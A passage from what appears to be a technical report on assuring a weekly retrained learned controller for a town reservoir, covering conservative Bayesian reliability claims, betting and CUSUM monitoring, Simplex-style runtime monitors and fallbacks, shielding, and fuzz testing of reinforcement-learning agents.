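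*IEC 61508* nevertheless requires anyone who relies on past service to start again from zero after a change. Salako and colleagues report that it accepts such experience only for an identical system in identical conditions of use, and they find this too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about ordinary bug fixes, stressed the danger. The harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and they could see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time. Lorenzo Strigini is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible, because a change that is usually harmless can still be the main source of risk in a system that otherwise almost never fails.

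Software engineers have long used reliability growth models to apply evidence from earlier versions of a program to later ones. The models track a program's reliability as developers find and repair one fault after another, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. In tests of a command and control system, for example, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure,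 and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

The more basic obstacle to applying a reliability growth model to a retrained controller is that its reliability may not follow a trend. Growth models assume that repairs generally improve a program. Retraining fits the controller to newer data, which may improve it, leave it as good as before, or make it worse in situations that the newer data do not contain.

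A long clean record across many versions does limit their average failure rate, though. Suppose the utility goes 2,995 days without a bad day while installing 428 versions. If the versions had different failure rates that averaged one bad day in 1,000, the chance of a clean record would be no higher than if every version had exactly that rate. This follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, applied to the daily chances of success. The record therefore excludes an average above one bad day in 1,000. But one version could have had a one-in-three chance of failing each day and, with some luck, got through its week without a failure, and the average would still be acceptable.

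The utility can draw conclusions about version 429 only by assuming that it comes from the same process as the others. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for development methods in general. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After a year of 52 good versions, this gives 53/54, or roughly one bad version a year. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that all 52 versions were known to be good, and a week without failures cannot show that a version is good. It also assumes that the next retraining will be similar to the previous ones, which may be false in the week after the dairy opens.

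### Believing that the new version is no worse

Besides the number of days without failure, the engineers know what they changed, and they may have a long record for the version they are replacing. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but it ordinarily requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may be unintentionally optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 99 per cent sure that the rate is below one in 1,000". The calculation then finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with that statement could give after the test results are included, so the true answer for anyone who holds the stated beliefs cannot be worse.

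*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a pair of systems. Its example is a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger, and that replaces an older program that did the same job in the same plant. The assessor supplies two beliefs. The first is that the old system's failure probability is at most *p*, held with doubt *α*. The second is that the new system is no worse than the old one, held with confidence *c*.

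The two doubts add up. The assessor can rely on the new system having a failure probability of *p* or better only if the old one was that good and the change did no harm, and the least probability consistent with the two beliefs is *c* − *α*. In the worst case before any test, the new system fails every time in all other circumstances. With *p* = 0.001, *α* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.9, the expected failure probability is then 11 per cent, even though the assessor is fairly confident in both systems. A few clean tests improve matters quickly, because a system that always fails would have failed them. Treating a day as one test, the formula gives the following worst-case expected rates for the reservoir:

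| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Before any test | After 7 clean days | After 1,000 clean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bad day in 2 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 780 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 147 | 1 in 960 |
| 99% | 1 in 48 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 990 |

These figures are averages over the assessor's beliefs, not 95 per cent limits, so they aren't directly comparable with the 35 per cent above. Still, a week of testing clearly proves much more when the assessor has some prior knowledge.

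No entry falls below one in 1,000, and none would even after a million days without a failure. The assessor has claimed only that the old version was at least that good and that the new one is at least as good as the old. In the worst case consistent with both claims, each version is exactly that good.

A fuller description of the old system lowers this floor but does not necessarily remove it. Littlewood and colleagues considered an old system with an average failure probability of about one in 1,000 and a complete distribution around that average. With 90 per cent confidence that the new system is no worse, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim better than about one failure in 9,500 demands, and with 99 per cent confidence the limit is about one in 99,000. The worst-case prior assigns the 10 per cent of doubt to the possibilities in which the old system was excellent, because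 doubt there weakens the claim most. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the supportable claims are one in 7,400 with 90 per cent confidence and one in 25,500 with 99 per cent, so by then this difference in confidence matters more than the next thousand tests.

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the floor disappears. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is still too optimistic, although it seems cautious. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected failure probability of about one in 112,000 after 100,000 failure-free tests, whereas the true worst case is one in 38,000. Failure-free tests soon rule out a terrible system but not a mediocre one, which can pass many tests. A new system that is no worse than the old one could still be mediocre in all the cases where the old one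 might have been terrible.

Another way to remove the floor is to argue that the old system may have no faults at all. If the assessor gives this a probability of 50 per cent, with the other figures as in the middle row of the table, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to about one in 27,000, and it keeps falling as tests accumulate. Such a claim can be reasonable for a short program with one well-defined job, but it is hard to imagine anyone making it for a learned controller that must handle any weather and any broken main a town might have.

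The result depends on *c*, so a utility would need a way to estimate it. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had put a number on it. For bug fixes they suggest at least 50 per cent, because programmers who try to improve a program succeed more often than not. Adding a safety device to an otherwise unchanged system justifies a much higher value, since the combination should fail only when the old system would have failed too. Neither argument applies to retraining. If the new version is another product of the same process, by symmetry it has about even odds of being at least as good as a typical earlier one. Its odds against an earlier version that has proved itself over years are probably lower, because that version is likely to be one of the better ones. Experiments can measure how often retraining makes a controller worse, as a later section describes, and would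 be a better basis for *c* than symmetry.

The other belief is no easier to justify. To be 99 per cent sure from failure-free operation alone that the old version fails on fewer than one day in 1,000, the utility needs about 4,600 failure-free days, or 12.6 years on a single reservoir. It may have such a record for a controller it has just retired, but not for last week's version. It could try to infer the latest version's reliability from that of the well-tested controller by assessing every update since. If it is 99 per cent confident that each of 52 updates is harmless, its confidence that the last version is no worse than the first is 59 per cent if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 48 per cent if they are not.

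Salako and colleagues studied how much the old version's clean days help when the assessor wants a 95 per cent confidence limit rather than an average. Their example is a car company that has tested in one city and wants to deploy in another, but the formulas are easy to adapt to the reservoir. Suppose the utility is 90 per cent sure that each version achieves a rate of one bad day in 100,000, and 95 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old. It wants to claim fewer than one bad day in 1,000. Without the old record, the new version needs about 755 clean days, far fewer than 2,995 because of the strong initial belief. With 4,600 clean days from the old version, it needs about 170. That is still about 24 weeks, so a version used for only one week cannot collect enough clean days to support the claim.

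If the old version had run for 100,000 days without failure, the new one would need about 1,120 failure-free days, more than with no old record at all. The long record makes it nearly certain that the old version was extremely reliable, but the stated beliefs still allow an extremely reliable system to have a poor successor, so the worst-case prior assigns the remaining doubt to that possibility. If the utility is only 80 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, no old record, however long, reduces the requirement below 755 days. Both results come from searching for the worst prior, and a real assessor might well know something that rules it out. The method is useful in practice because the assessor has to state that knowledge.

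### Watching for deterioration in service

A utility that can't prove much about a version before installing it can still monitor it closely afterwards. It has to decide how many bad days, and how close together, justify an alarm. Running an ordinary significance test every evening would eventually raise a false alarm over an acceptable controller, because each test has some chance of mistaking bad luck for a fault.

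Betting provides a way around this. Suppose the criterion is that no day should have more than a 1 per cent chance of being bad. To make the example realistic, a bad day here is one when the level dips below 2.0 metres, which is undesirable but does no lasting harm. The tester opens an imaginary account with 1 unit and each day bets that the controller is worse than this. Let *X* be 1 for a bad day and 0 for a clean one, and let *p*₀ be the acceptable rate. Every evening the tester multiplies the account by 1 + *k*(*X* − *p*₀), where *k* sets the size of the bet, and raises an alarm if the account reaches 20. With *p*₀ = 0.01 and *k* = 10, a clean day multiplies the account by 0.9 and a bad one by 10.9. Two dips in the first week look like this:

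| Day | Outcome | Multiplier | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | clean | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | bad | 10.9 | 8.83 |
| 4 | clean | 0.9 | 7.95 |
| 5 | bad | 10.9 | 86.6 |

The alarm sounds on day 5. If bad days really have a 1 per cent chance, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 10.9, which is exactly 1. If the controller is better than that, the tester loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The tester can therefore check the total every evening, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the installation is still at most 5 per cent.

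The argument still holds if the controller changes. It requires only that, if the controller is acceptable, the chance of a bad day is at most 1 per cent each day, given everything recorded up to then. The rate may vary below this limit, the days may depend on one another, and the engineers may install a new version every Monday or let the controller learn after every reading. The multiplier is still 1 or less on average each day, so the bound still holds. The tester may also change the size of the bet, as long as this happens before the day's outcome is known. Betting more in the days after an update would make sense. With *k* = 50 on the first day of a fresh account, a single dip would trigger the alarm.

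The condition applies to every day, not to the yearly average. If a heatwave raises the chance of a dip to 10 per cent for a fortnight, the account may reach 20 even though the controller stays within 1 per cent over the year. The utility can set a higher *p*₀ for days with a hot forecast, or it can treat the alarm as useful information about heatwaves.

This kind of account also reacts slowly after a long run of clean days. A hundred of them shrink it to about 1/38,000, and the controller would then have to fail six days running to set off the alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by keeping a running score that never falls below zero. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s to catch machines drifting out of adjustment. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of bad days and an unacceptable one, say 1 and 5 per cent. Each bad day then adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61,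 to the score, and each clean day subtracts 0.04. With the alarm set at 3, the two dips in the table again trigger it on day 5, and they would do so just as fast after a hundred clean days.

The two methods are closely related. The CUSUM score is the logarithm of a betting account with *k* of about 4 that is topped up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. An alarm at 3 corresponds to an account of 20. Because of the top-ups, however, the 5 per cent lifetime guarantee no longer holds, and a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm about any controller that has an occasional bad day. The utility can control how often this happens by setting the alarm level. A level of ln 1,000, or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, even while the controller changes, provided that it stays acceptable. The drawback is that at this level at least five bad days must fall close together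 before the alarm is raised.

Neither method can approve a version before it runs. An account that has stayed low for a year shows that the controllers in use gave little cause for alarm, but Monday's controller has no outcomes yet. The monitor detects a bad controller by counting its failures. At the original bet size, a version that lets the level dip every other day would trigger an alarm on a fresh account after two dips, typically within about four days. A utility can accept two dips, but it can't accept even one empty reservoir, so for that failure it has to monitor a milder and more frequent warning sign instead.

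The tester can also bet the other way, that the controller is better than one bad day in 1,000. If the tester stakes as much as the rules allow, each clean day multiplies the account by 1/0.999, and a bad day empties it. The account reaches 20 after 2,995 clean days, the same figure as in the first table. An update partway through does not invalidate the bet, but the winnings are then evidence about the whole series of versions, and the newest has contributed only the days it has served.

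## Fixed limits around a controller that changes

A controller version that runs for only a week builds up little evidence about its safety, so engineers can make the system's safety depend mainly on parts that stay the same. They put a monitor between the learned controller and the equipment to check each proposed action. If an action could take the process somewhere dangerous, the monitor switches control to a fallback, a simple controller or manual procedure that testers have examined separately. The engineers can then retrain the learned controller every week while evidence about the monitor and the fallback keeps accumulating.

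### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the reasoning behind this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items. A short program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, so the engineers could replace the fast program every week without affecting the proof.

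A pump command is harder to check than a sorted list, because two different pump schedules can both be right. Sha's answer is that the monitor only needs to check whether the fallback could still handle the state that a command leads to, not whether the command is correct. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which excludes unacceptable outcomes, from a smaller recovery region, where the fallback can always keep the process safe. The monitor has to act while the process is still in the recovery region.

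Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Simplex suits retrained controllers because engineers first proposed it for a similar purpose. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran. The fallback can also be much less capable than the controller it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes in proposing Simplex for controllers built on large general-purpose models. The reservoir's fallback, for example, has to prevent an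 overflow but doesn't have to save electricity.

### When to close the valve

Suppose the reservoir fills through an inlet valve, and the fallback for high water is to close the valve and stop the pumps. The two pumps alone raise the level by less than 0.007 metres a minute, but an emergency connection to a neighbouring town feeds the same inlet. With both sources at full flow, the level rises by at most 0.02 metres a minute. The valve takes five minutes to close. The gauge reports once a minute and can be wrong by 0.05 metres. To keep the water below 5.0 metres, the monitor has to allow for all of these:

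| Allowance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rise while the valve closes | 5 minutes × 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Rise before the next reading | 1 minute × 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gauge reads too low | maximum error | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.17 |

The monitor must therefore act when the gauge shows 4.83 metres. In the worst case, the gauge reads just under 4.83 when the water is just under 4.88. A minute later the water is just under 4.90, the reading passes the threshold, and the valve starts to close. The valve is shut five minutes later, with the water just under 5.0.

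*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general form of this calculation. The designer shrinks the set of recoverable states by the fastest rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. The calculation doesn't use the learned controller, so it holds for all 52 versions in a year. On the night schedule A overfilled the reservoir, a monitor with an accurate gauge would have started to close the valve at about 05:14.

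The margin takes up 170 cubic metres of storage, about 50 minutes of daytime demand. It also causes false alarms. Schedule A reaches 4.8 metres at six every morning, and a gauge that reads 0.05 metres too high would trigger the fallback a few minutes before six on a normal day.

### Shields and the model they need

Shielding applies the same idea to the individual actions of a learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to automatically build a program, called a shield, that stops the policy from violating a safety requirement. The shield is built from the requirement, written in temporal logic, and a simplified model of the environment. It depends only on the policy's inputs and outputs, so it can stay in place when the policy changes. In the paper's experiments, shielded policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

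The shield does need an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and drift can make that model wrong. Suppose the town draws 350 cubic metres an hour on a hot afternoon. If the shield's model has each of the two pumps delivering 200 cubic metres an hour, it predicts that running both will raise the reservoir level by 5 centimetres an hour. If wear has reduced each pump to 160, the level will fall by 3 centimetres an hour. The shield could then let the reservoir run low because its model wrongly predicts that the pumps can refill it.

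Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single model with a set of possible ones. Their shield guarantees that the policy meets its requirement with a chosen probability even under the worst model in the set. They also prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe in this sense. The utility could specify that a pump delivers anywhere from 150 to 200 cubic metres an hour. The guarantee would then cover the worn pumps, but it would no longer hold if their output fell to 140.

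### A practice for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for this design, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It separates the outer bounds, which the system must never cross, from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the reservoir, these are 5.0 and 4.83 metres. If the process crosses an outer bound even after the fallback takes over, the whole system has failed. The practice also limits use to conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the fallback can deal with it, so detecting a burst main is not enough if the fallback cannot replace the lost water.

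The 2021 edition of ASTM's aviation practice is meant to let manufacturers upgrade the unverified part after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. A utility that retrains its controller weekly would want the same. It could use the practice as a model, but following it would not give the utility approval. ASTM also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

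*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a worked example in which a human pilot is the unverified part. When a US Air Force F-16 is about to hit the ground, an automatic system takes control, performs a predefined roll and pull as the fallback, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

### What still needs testing

The monitor is ordinary software with a specification, so the tester can list its expected outputs, which isn't possible for the learned controller. The monitor should leave the learned controller in charge at 4.82 metres and hand over to the fallback at 4.83 metres or when the reading is missing. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not corrupt or delay the monitor or the fallback. A tester can check this by making the learned controller crash or use all of a shared computer's processing time.

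The sensors need their own tests because the calculation depends on an accurate figure for gauge error. If the gauge drifts until it reads 0.10 metres too low, the water can reach 5.05 metres even when the monitor works perfectly. ASTM requires checking whether readings are consistent with one another. For example, if two pumps run for an hour while the town draws 100 cubic metres, the level should rise by 30 centimetres, so a reading that hasn't changed is suspect.

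Switching delay is the time from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery. The water can rise another 2 centimetres for each extra minute of delay. A valve that once closed in five minutes but now takes eight could let the water reach 5.06 metres, so the utility has to time the valve at installation and regularly afterwards.

Testers must also try the fallback from every state in which it might take over. In normal running, the water is between 4.78 and 4.90 metres when the fallback takes over, but either pump may be on or off and the emergency connection may be open or shut. Testers must also cover unusual starts. If the monitor restarts after a power cut when the water is already at 4.95 metres, closing the valve may be too late. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation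 can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. This allows more capable fallbacks, but the proof of safety then depends on those checks and the predictions they use.

Finally, the tester has to measure how often each new version triggers the monitor. Suppose a version triggers it on one day in 50, or 7.3 times a year. Overflows then stay below one in 100 years only if the fallback fails in fewer than one in 730 handovers. By the rule for failure-free testing, about 2,200 successful handovers would show this with 95 per cent confidence. At ten minutes each, they would take about 15 days, whereas waiting for overflows on one reservoir would take 300 years. The results also carry over to the next version if it hands over in similar states and the monitor never misses a dangerous one.

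However, if a later version triggers the monitor every day, the same fallback could allow an overflow every two years. The utility's acceptance criteria therefore need to include a limit on the trigger rate. Triggers are much more common than overflows, so a simulator or a few weeks of service can reveal a rate that is too high.

### Data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are an early case of a learned controller working within limits set by operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that an earlier system only made recommendations, which staff could accept or ignore. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use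 and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, checked the rest against the operators' limits, and sent its choice to the data centre, where a local control system checked it against separate limits. Operators could switch to conventional rules at any time, and the system automatically reverted to a neutral state if it violated a limit.

Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, by the company's own figures, the improvement over past performance rose from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months as training data accumulated. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local checks rejected an action or how often the fallback took over, which a tester would need to know to judge the protection.

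In a later trial, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar controller at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, homes and a clinic. They retrained it daily and alternated it with the existing rule-based controller for three months at each site. The retrained controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The energy comparison is fairly strong because it adjusted for weather and demand, but three months is a short time in which to observe rare failures.

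The trial also shows how hard it is to keep the limits fixed. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as permitted temperature settings, and 24 on later sensor readings. A program can check the action limits directly, but the controller enforced the sensor limits using predictions from its own neural networks, which changed every day. The sensor limits therefore did little to reduce what testers had to prove about the networks. The building's own control system could still alter an unsafe action, but several times during the trial, engineers changed the software that passed commands to the equipment. The supposedly fixed part needs a new test after each change of that kind.

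There is still little evidence from longer service. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a learned controller in a working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use of AI for cooling but warns that published savings are not always comparable. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the development of algorithms. Savings would in any case show little about whether the limits and fallbacks work.

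### Where fixed limits fall short

A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but struggled to list every limit in advance. The reservoir's monitor would stop an overflow but would not prevent slower harms such as pump wear and stale water. Adding more limits helps, but they can conflict. In the cooling trial, some combinations of limits left no permitted action. A utility would face this if the incoming water were contaminated while the reservoir was nearly empty, because one limit would require a closed valve and the other an open one.

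The fallback can also be dangerous. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but if nobody reopens it, the town will draw the water down to the lower limit in less than a day. For low water, the obvious fallback is to run both pumps, but how early they must start depends on demand. If a heatwave raises demand to 500 cubic metres an hour for six hours, the level falls by 0.6 metres even with both pumps running. The fallback would have to take over at 1.6 metres or higher, and earlier still if one pump were broken.

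Fixed limits can fail if the controller and the monitor share a sensor. If both read the same reservoir gauge and it sticks at 4.0 metres, the controller may keep filling the reservoir while the monitor detects no problem. A separate float switch avoids this failure, though a power cut could still disable both the gauge and the switch.

If the monitor returns control as soon as the gauge drops below 4.83 metres, the controller may reopen the valve and trigger another closure within minutes. Such frequent switching wears the valve and disturbs the pressure in the pipes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original Simplex design avoided this by leaving the fallback in charge permanently, and adds a way to switch back. The utility could wait to return control until the level falls to 4.5 metres, which takes about 100 minutes in the daytime. If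 the controller is retrained on data that include days when the monitor intervened, it may learn that filling at full speed near the top is harmless, because the water always stopped in time. Engineers should therefore mark interventions in the data and count them against the controller.

The method works best when the process has a simple safe state to return to. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI control and notes that safe states and procedures differ by sector. A power grid has no simple safe state, because supply must match demand at every moment and disconnecting equipment can cause further failures. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60. If a fallback disconnects one, the other has to carry 120 and may fail. The fallback therefore has to keep the grid running, and testing it may be almost as hard as testing the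 controller it replaces.

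## Simulator experiments: fuzzing the inputs

A utility that simulates only ordinary days learns little about how its controller fails, because failures tend to need an unusual combination of events. Fuzzing searches for such combinations automatically. A program makes up a scenario, runs the controller through it, and uses the result to choose what to try next. The simplest alternative is random testing, which chooses each scenario without using earlier results. The main experiments used simulated robots, cars and drones rather than pumps or power lines, so their numbers don't apply to a water utility, although the method does.

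### The fuzzing loop

For the reservoir, the loop has seven steps:

1. Pick a starting scenario from a pool, which at first holds recorded or randomly generated days.
2. Alter it slightly, for example by raising demand for an hour, adding an error to the level gauge, or delaying the moment when a pump obeys a command.
3. Discard the result if it could not happen, such as a town drawing a negative amount of water.
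4. Run the controller through the altered scenario in the simulator.
5. Check the outcome against the acceptance criteria, and save the scenario as a failure if the run breaks one.
6. If the run passes but looks promising, add the scenario to the pool.
7. Return to step 1 until time runs out.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuzzer, CureFuzz, that works much like this. It fills the pool by random sampling for two hours, then fuzzes for 12 hours. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals, but the policy must stay fixed throughout, so the results apply to only one version.

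Suppose that on quiet nights this week's version of the reservoir controller runs both pumps until the gauge reads 4.8 metres, then stops them. The fuzzer starts from a recorded holiday night when the town drew only 50 cubic metres an hour, so the water rose by 35 centimetres an hour. The robustness score for the level range is the smallest distance between the water level and either limit.

| Run | Scenario | Peak level (m) | Score (m) | Result |
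|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet night | 4.80 | 0.20 | Starting scenario |
| 2 | Run 1, with more demand at breakfast | 4.80 | 0.20 | Discard |
| 3 | Run 1, with the gauge reading 0.10 m too low | 4.90 | 0.10 | Keep in pool |
| 4 | Run 3, with the pumps stopping 20 minutes late | 5.02 | −0.02 | Save as failure |

The late stop alone would have raised the water to only 4.92 metres, so the overflow needs both faults. If one run in 50 has a large enough gauge error and one in 50 has a long enough delay, random testing needs 2,500 runs on average to get both together. A fuzzer that keeps run 3 and varies it needs about 100 runs, 50 to find the gauge error and 50 more to find the delay. This reduction depends on the gauge error lowering the score by itself. If the water level stayed normal until both faults were present, the fuzzer would not keep run 3 and would do no better than random testing.

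The tester also has to choose the alterations well. The Lamarr Institute's *Fuzzy testing for AI systems*, a 2021 introduction, points out that blurring and distorting a picture of a dog will practically never turn it into an orange. Similarly, small changes to a demand curve will hardly ever produce a burst main. If the utility wants to test bursts, someone has to add them to the list of alterations.

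A monitor can hide controller faults that fuzzing would otherwise reveal. If a monitor starts closing the inlet valve when the gauge shows 4.83 metres, the water in run 4 peaks at about 4.96 metres and the run passes. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in visual implants, where a neural network converts camera images into electrical pulses for the retina or the brain. The implant's firmware reduces or drops unsafe pulses. This protects the patient but conceals whether the network is safe, so the researchers fuzzed the network and checked its raw outputs against limits on charge and current. A utility could likewise fuzz the controller without the monitor, or count every intervention by the monitor as a finding. It should also fuzz the two together, because the town will depend on the combined system.

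### What guides the search

A reasonable controller passes nearly every run, so pass/fail results alone give a fuzzer little guidance. The fuzzer also needs a way to choose which passing scenarios to alter further.

The reservoir example used a low score. When the score comes from a requirement in temporal logic, engineers call the search falsification, and have used it on conventional control systems for many years. An optimiser varies the inputs to push the robustness score below zero. It can get stuck where every small change to the inputs raises the score, even though very different inputs would lower it. Combining requirements with "and" causes another difficulty, because the combined score is the smallest of the individual scores. If the water level is always closer to its limit than the pressure is, the search may never explore what makes the pressure drop.

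Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second program controls the disturbances minute by minute, and it earns reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances to do so. On the reservoir, it would earn more for an overflow caused by a quiet night and a slightly slow valve than for one that requires the gauge and both pumps to fail at once. The method is useful when testers want the most probable route to a failure. However, it needs a probability for each disturbance, and a utility may lack the records to estimate how often its gauge misreads by 10 centimetres.

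A fuzzer can also look for novelty, so that it doesn't keep finding variations on one failure. CureFuzz measures novelty with two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to imitate the first on every state the fuzzer has met, so its imitation is good for familiar states and poor for unfamiliar ones. The size of the error serves as the measure of novelty. CureFuzz then gives each scenario in the pool a weight

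*E* = e^(−*αr*) + e^(*βi*) + *γd*

where *r* is the reward the policy earned, *i* is the novelty, *d* is how far the final state moves after a tiny change to the start, and *α*, *β* and *γ* set the balance between them. It picks each scenario with a probability proportional to *E*. Scenarios in which the policy did badly, or which were new or unstable, therefore come up more often.

Coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised, commonly by counting the lines of code run. That count means little for a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever the input. In 2017, researchers proposed instead counting how many of the network's neurons, its small computing units, the tests had strongly activated. Several teams soon questioned this measure, and the Lamarr Institute called it controversial in 2021. Downing and colleagues cite four studies from 2019 to 2024 to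 support the view that neuron coverage is often a poor guide to a network's outputs. A line of code that no test has run may contain a bug that the tests cannot reveal, but an inactive neuron has no comparable meaning because the network's behaviour comes from many neurons acting together.

Downing and colleagues compared neuron coverage with measures based on the outputs, giving each the same computing time. One of their measures divides the range of every output into bands, and the fuzzer keeps any input whose output falls in a new band. Another does the same with the output's distance from each safety limit. These two measures found more violations, and more varied ones, than neuron coverage or random images. For the reservoir, the tester could divide the robustness score into bands of 10 centimetres and keep any scenario that reaches a new band. The advantage may not carry over in full,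 because an implant turns one image into one set of pulses, while a controller makes 1,440 decisions a day that affect one another.

Measuring coverage of scenarios or states also has a weakness, because the figure depends on how finely the tester divides them. When He and colleagues divided each variable of a driving simulator into five bands, CureFuzz reached 8 per cent of the possible combinations. With ten bands it reached 3.4 per cent, and neither figure measures how much of the danger the tests explored.

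Finally, a model can predict which scenarios will fail before anyone runs them. In *SAFLITE*, Zhu, Skapars and colleagues (2024) had a language model score proposed drone tests from 0 to 10 by how likely they were to break a stated safety rule. Adding this step to three existing fuzzers increased their yield of rule-breaking tests by 234.5, 33.3 and 17.8 per cent. In a separate check on 117 flight logs, the best model, GPT-3.5, told problem flights from normal ones only 69 per cent of the time. A mediocre predictor can still be useful because the simulator checks its guesses, so a wrong guess only wastes a run. But it can also lead the search away from failures it doesn't predict, which is a reason to keep some tests random.

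### Five fuzzers and random testing

Testers need to know which of the many possible guides work. Until recently the evidence came mostly from people who had built a fuzzer and were comparing it with one or two others. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five fuzzers and random testing, each run on the same hardware for 12 hours, with every run repeated five times. The three simulated tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, in which a car drives through city traffic. A "crash" is any outright failure, such as the robot falling over or the car not reaching its destination in time. The policies were fairly robust, failing in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of 1,000 random scenarios.

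MDPFuzz, in its original form, fits a statistical model to the sequences of states it has seen and favours unlikely ones. QDFuzz tries to collect crashes that differ in behaviour. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. G-Model generates unusual scenarios with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The fifth fuzzer was CureFuzz. For the two harder tasks, Kang and colleagues report these averages:

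| Method | BipedalWalker: tests | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | CARLA: tests | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 |
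| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but its lead varied. On MountainCar it found 5,861 crashes and random testing found 5,731, which is practically a tie. On BipedalWalker it found 49 per cent more than random testing. In CARLA it found 85 per cent more on average, a gap of 134 crashes, but the standard deviation across its five runs was about 160, and five runs are too few to say how large the advantage is there. The paper's significance test ranks MDPFuzz first over the three tasks together.

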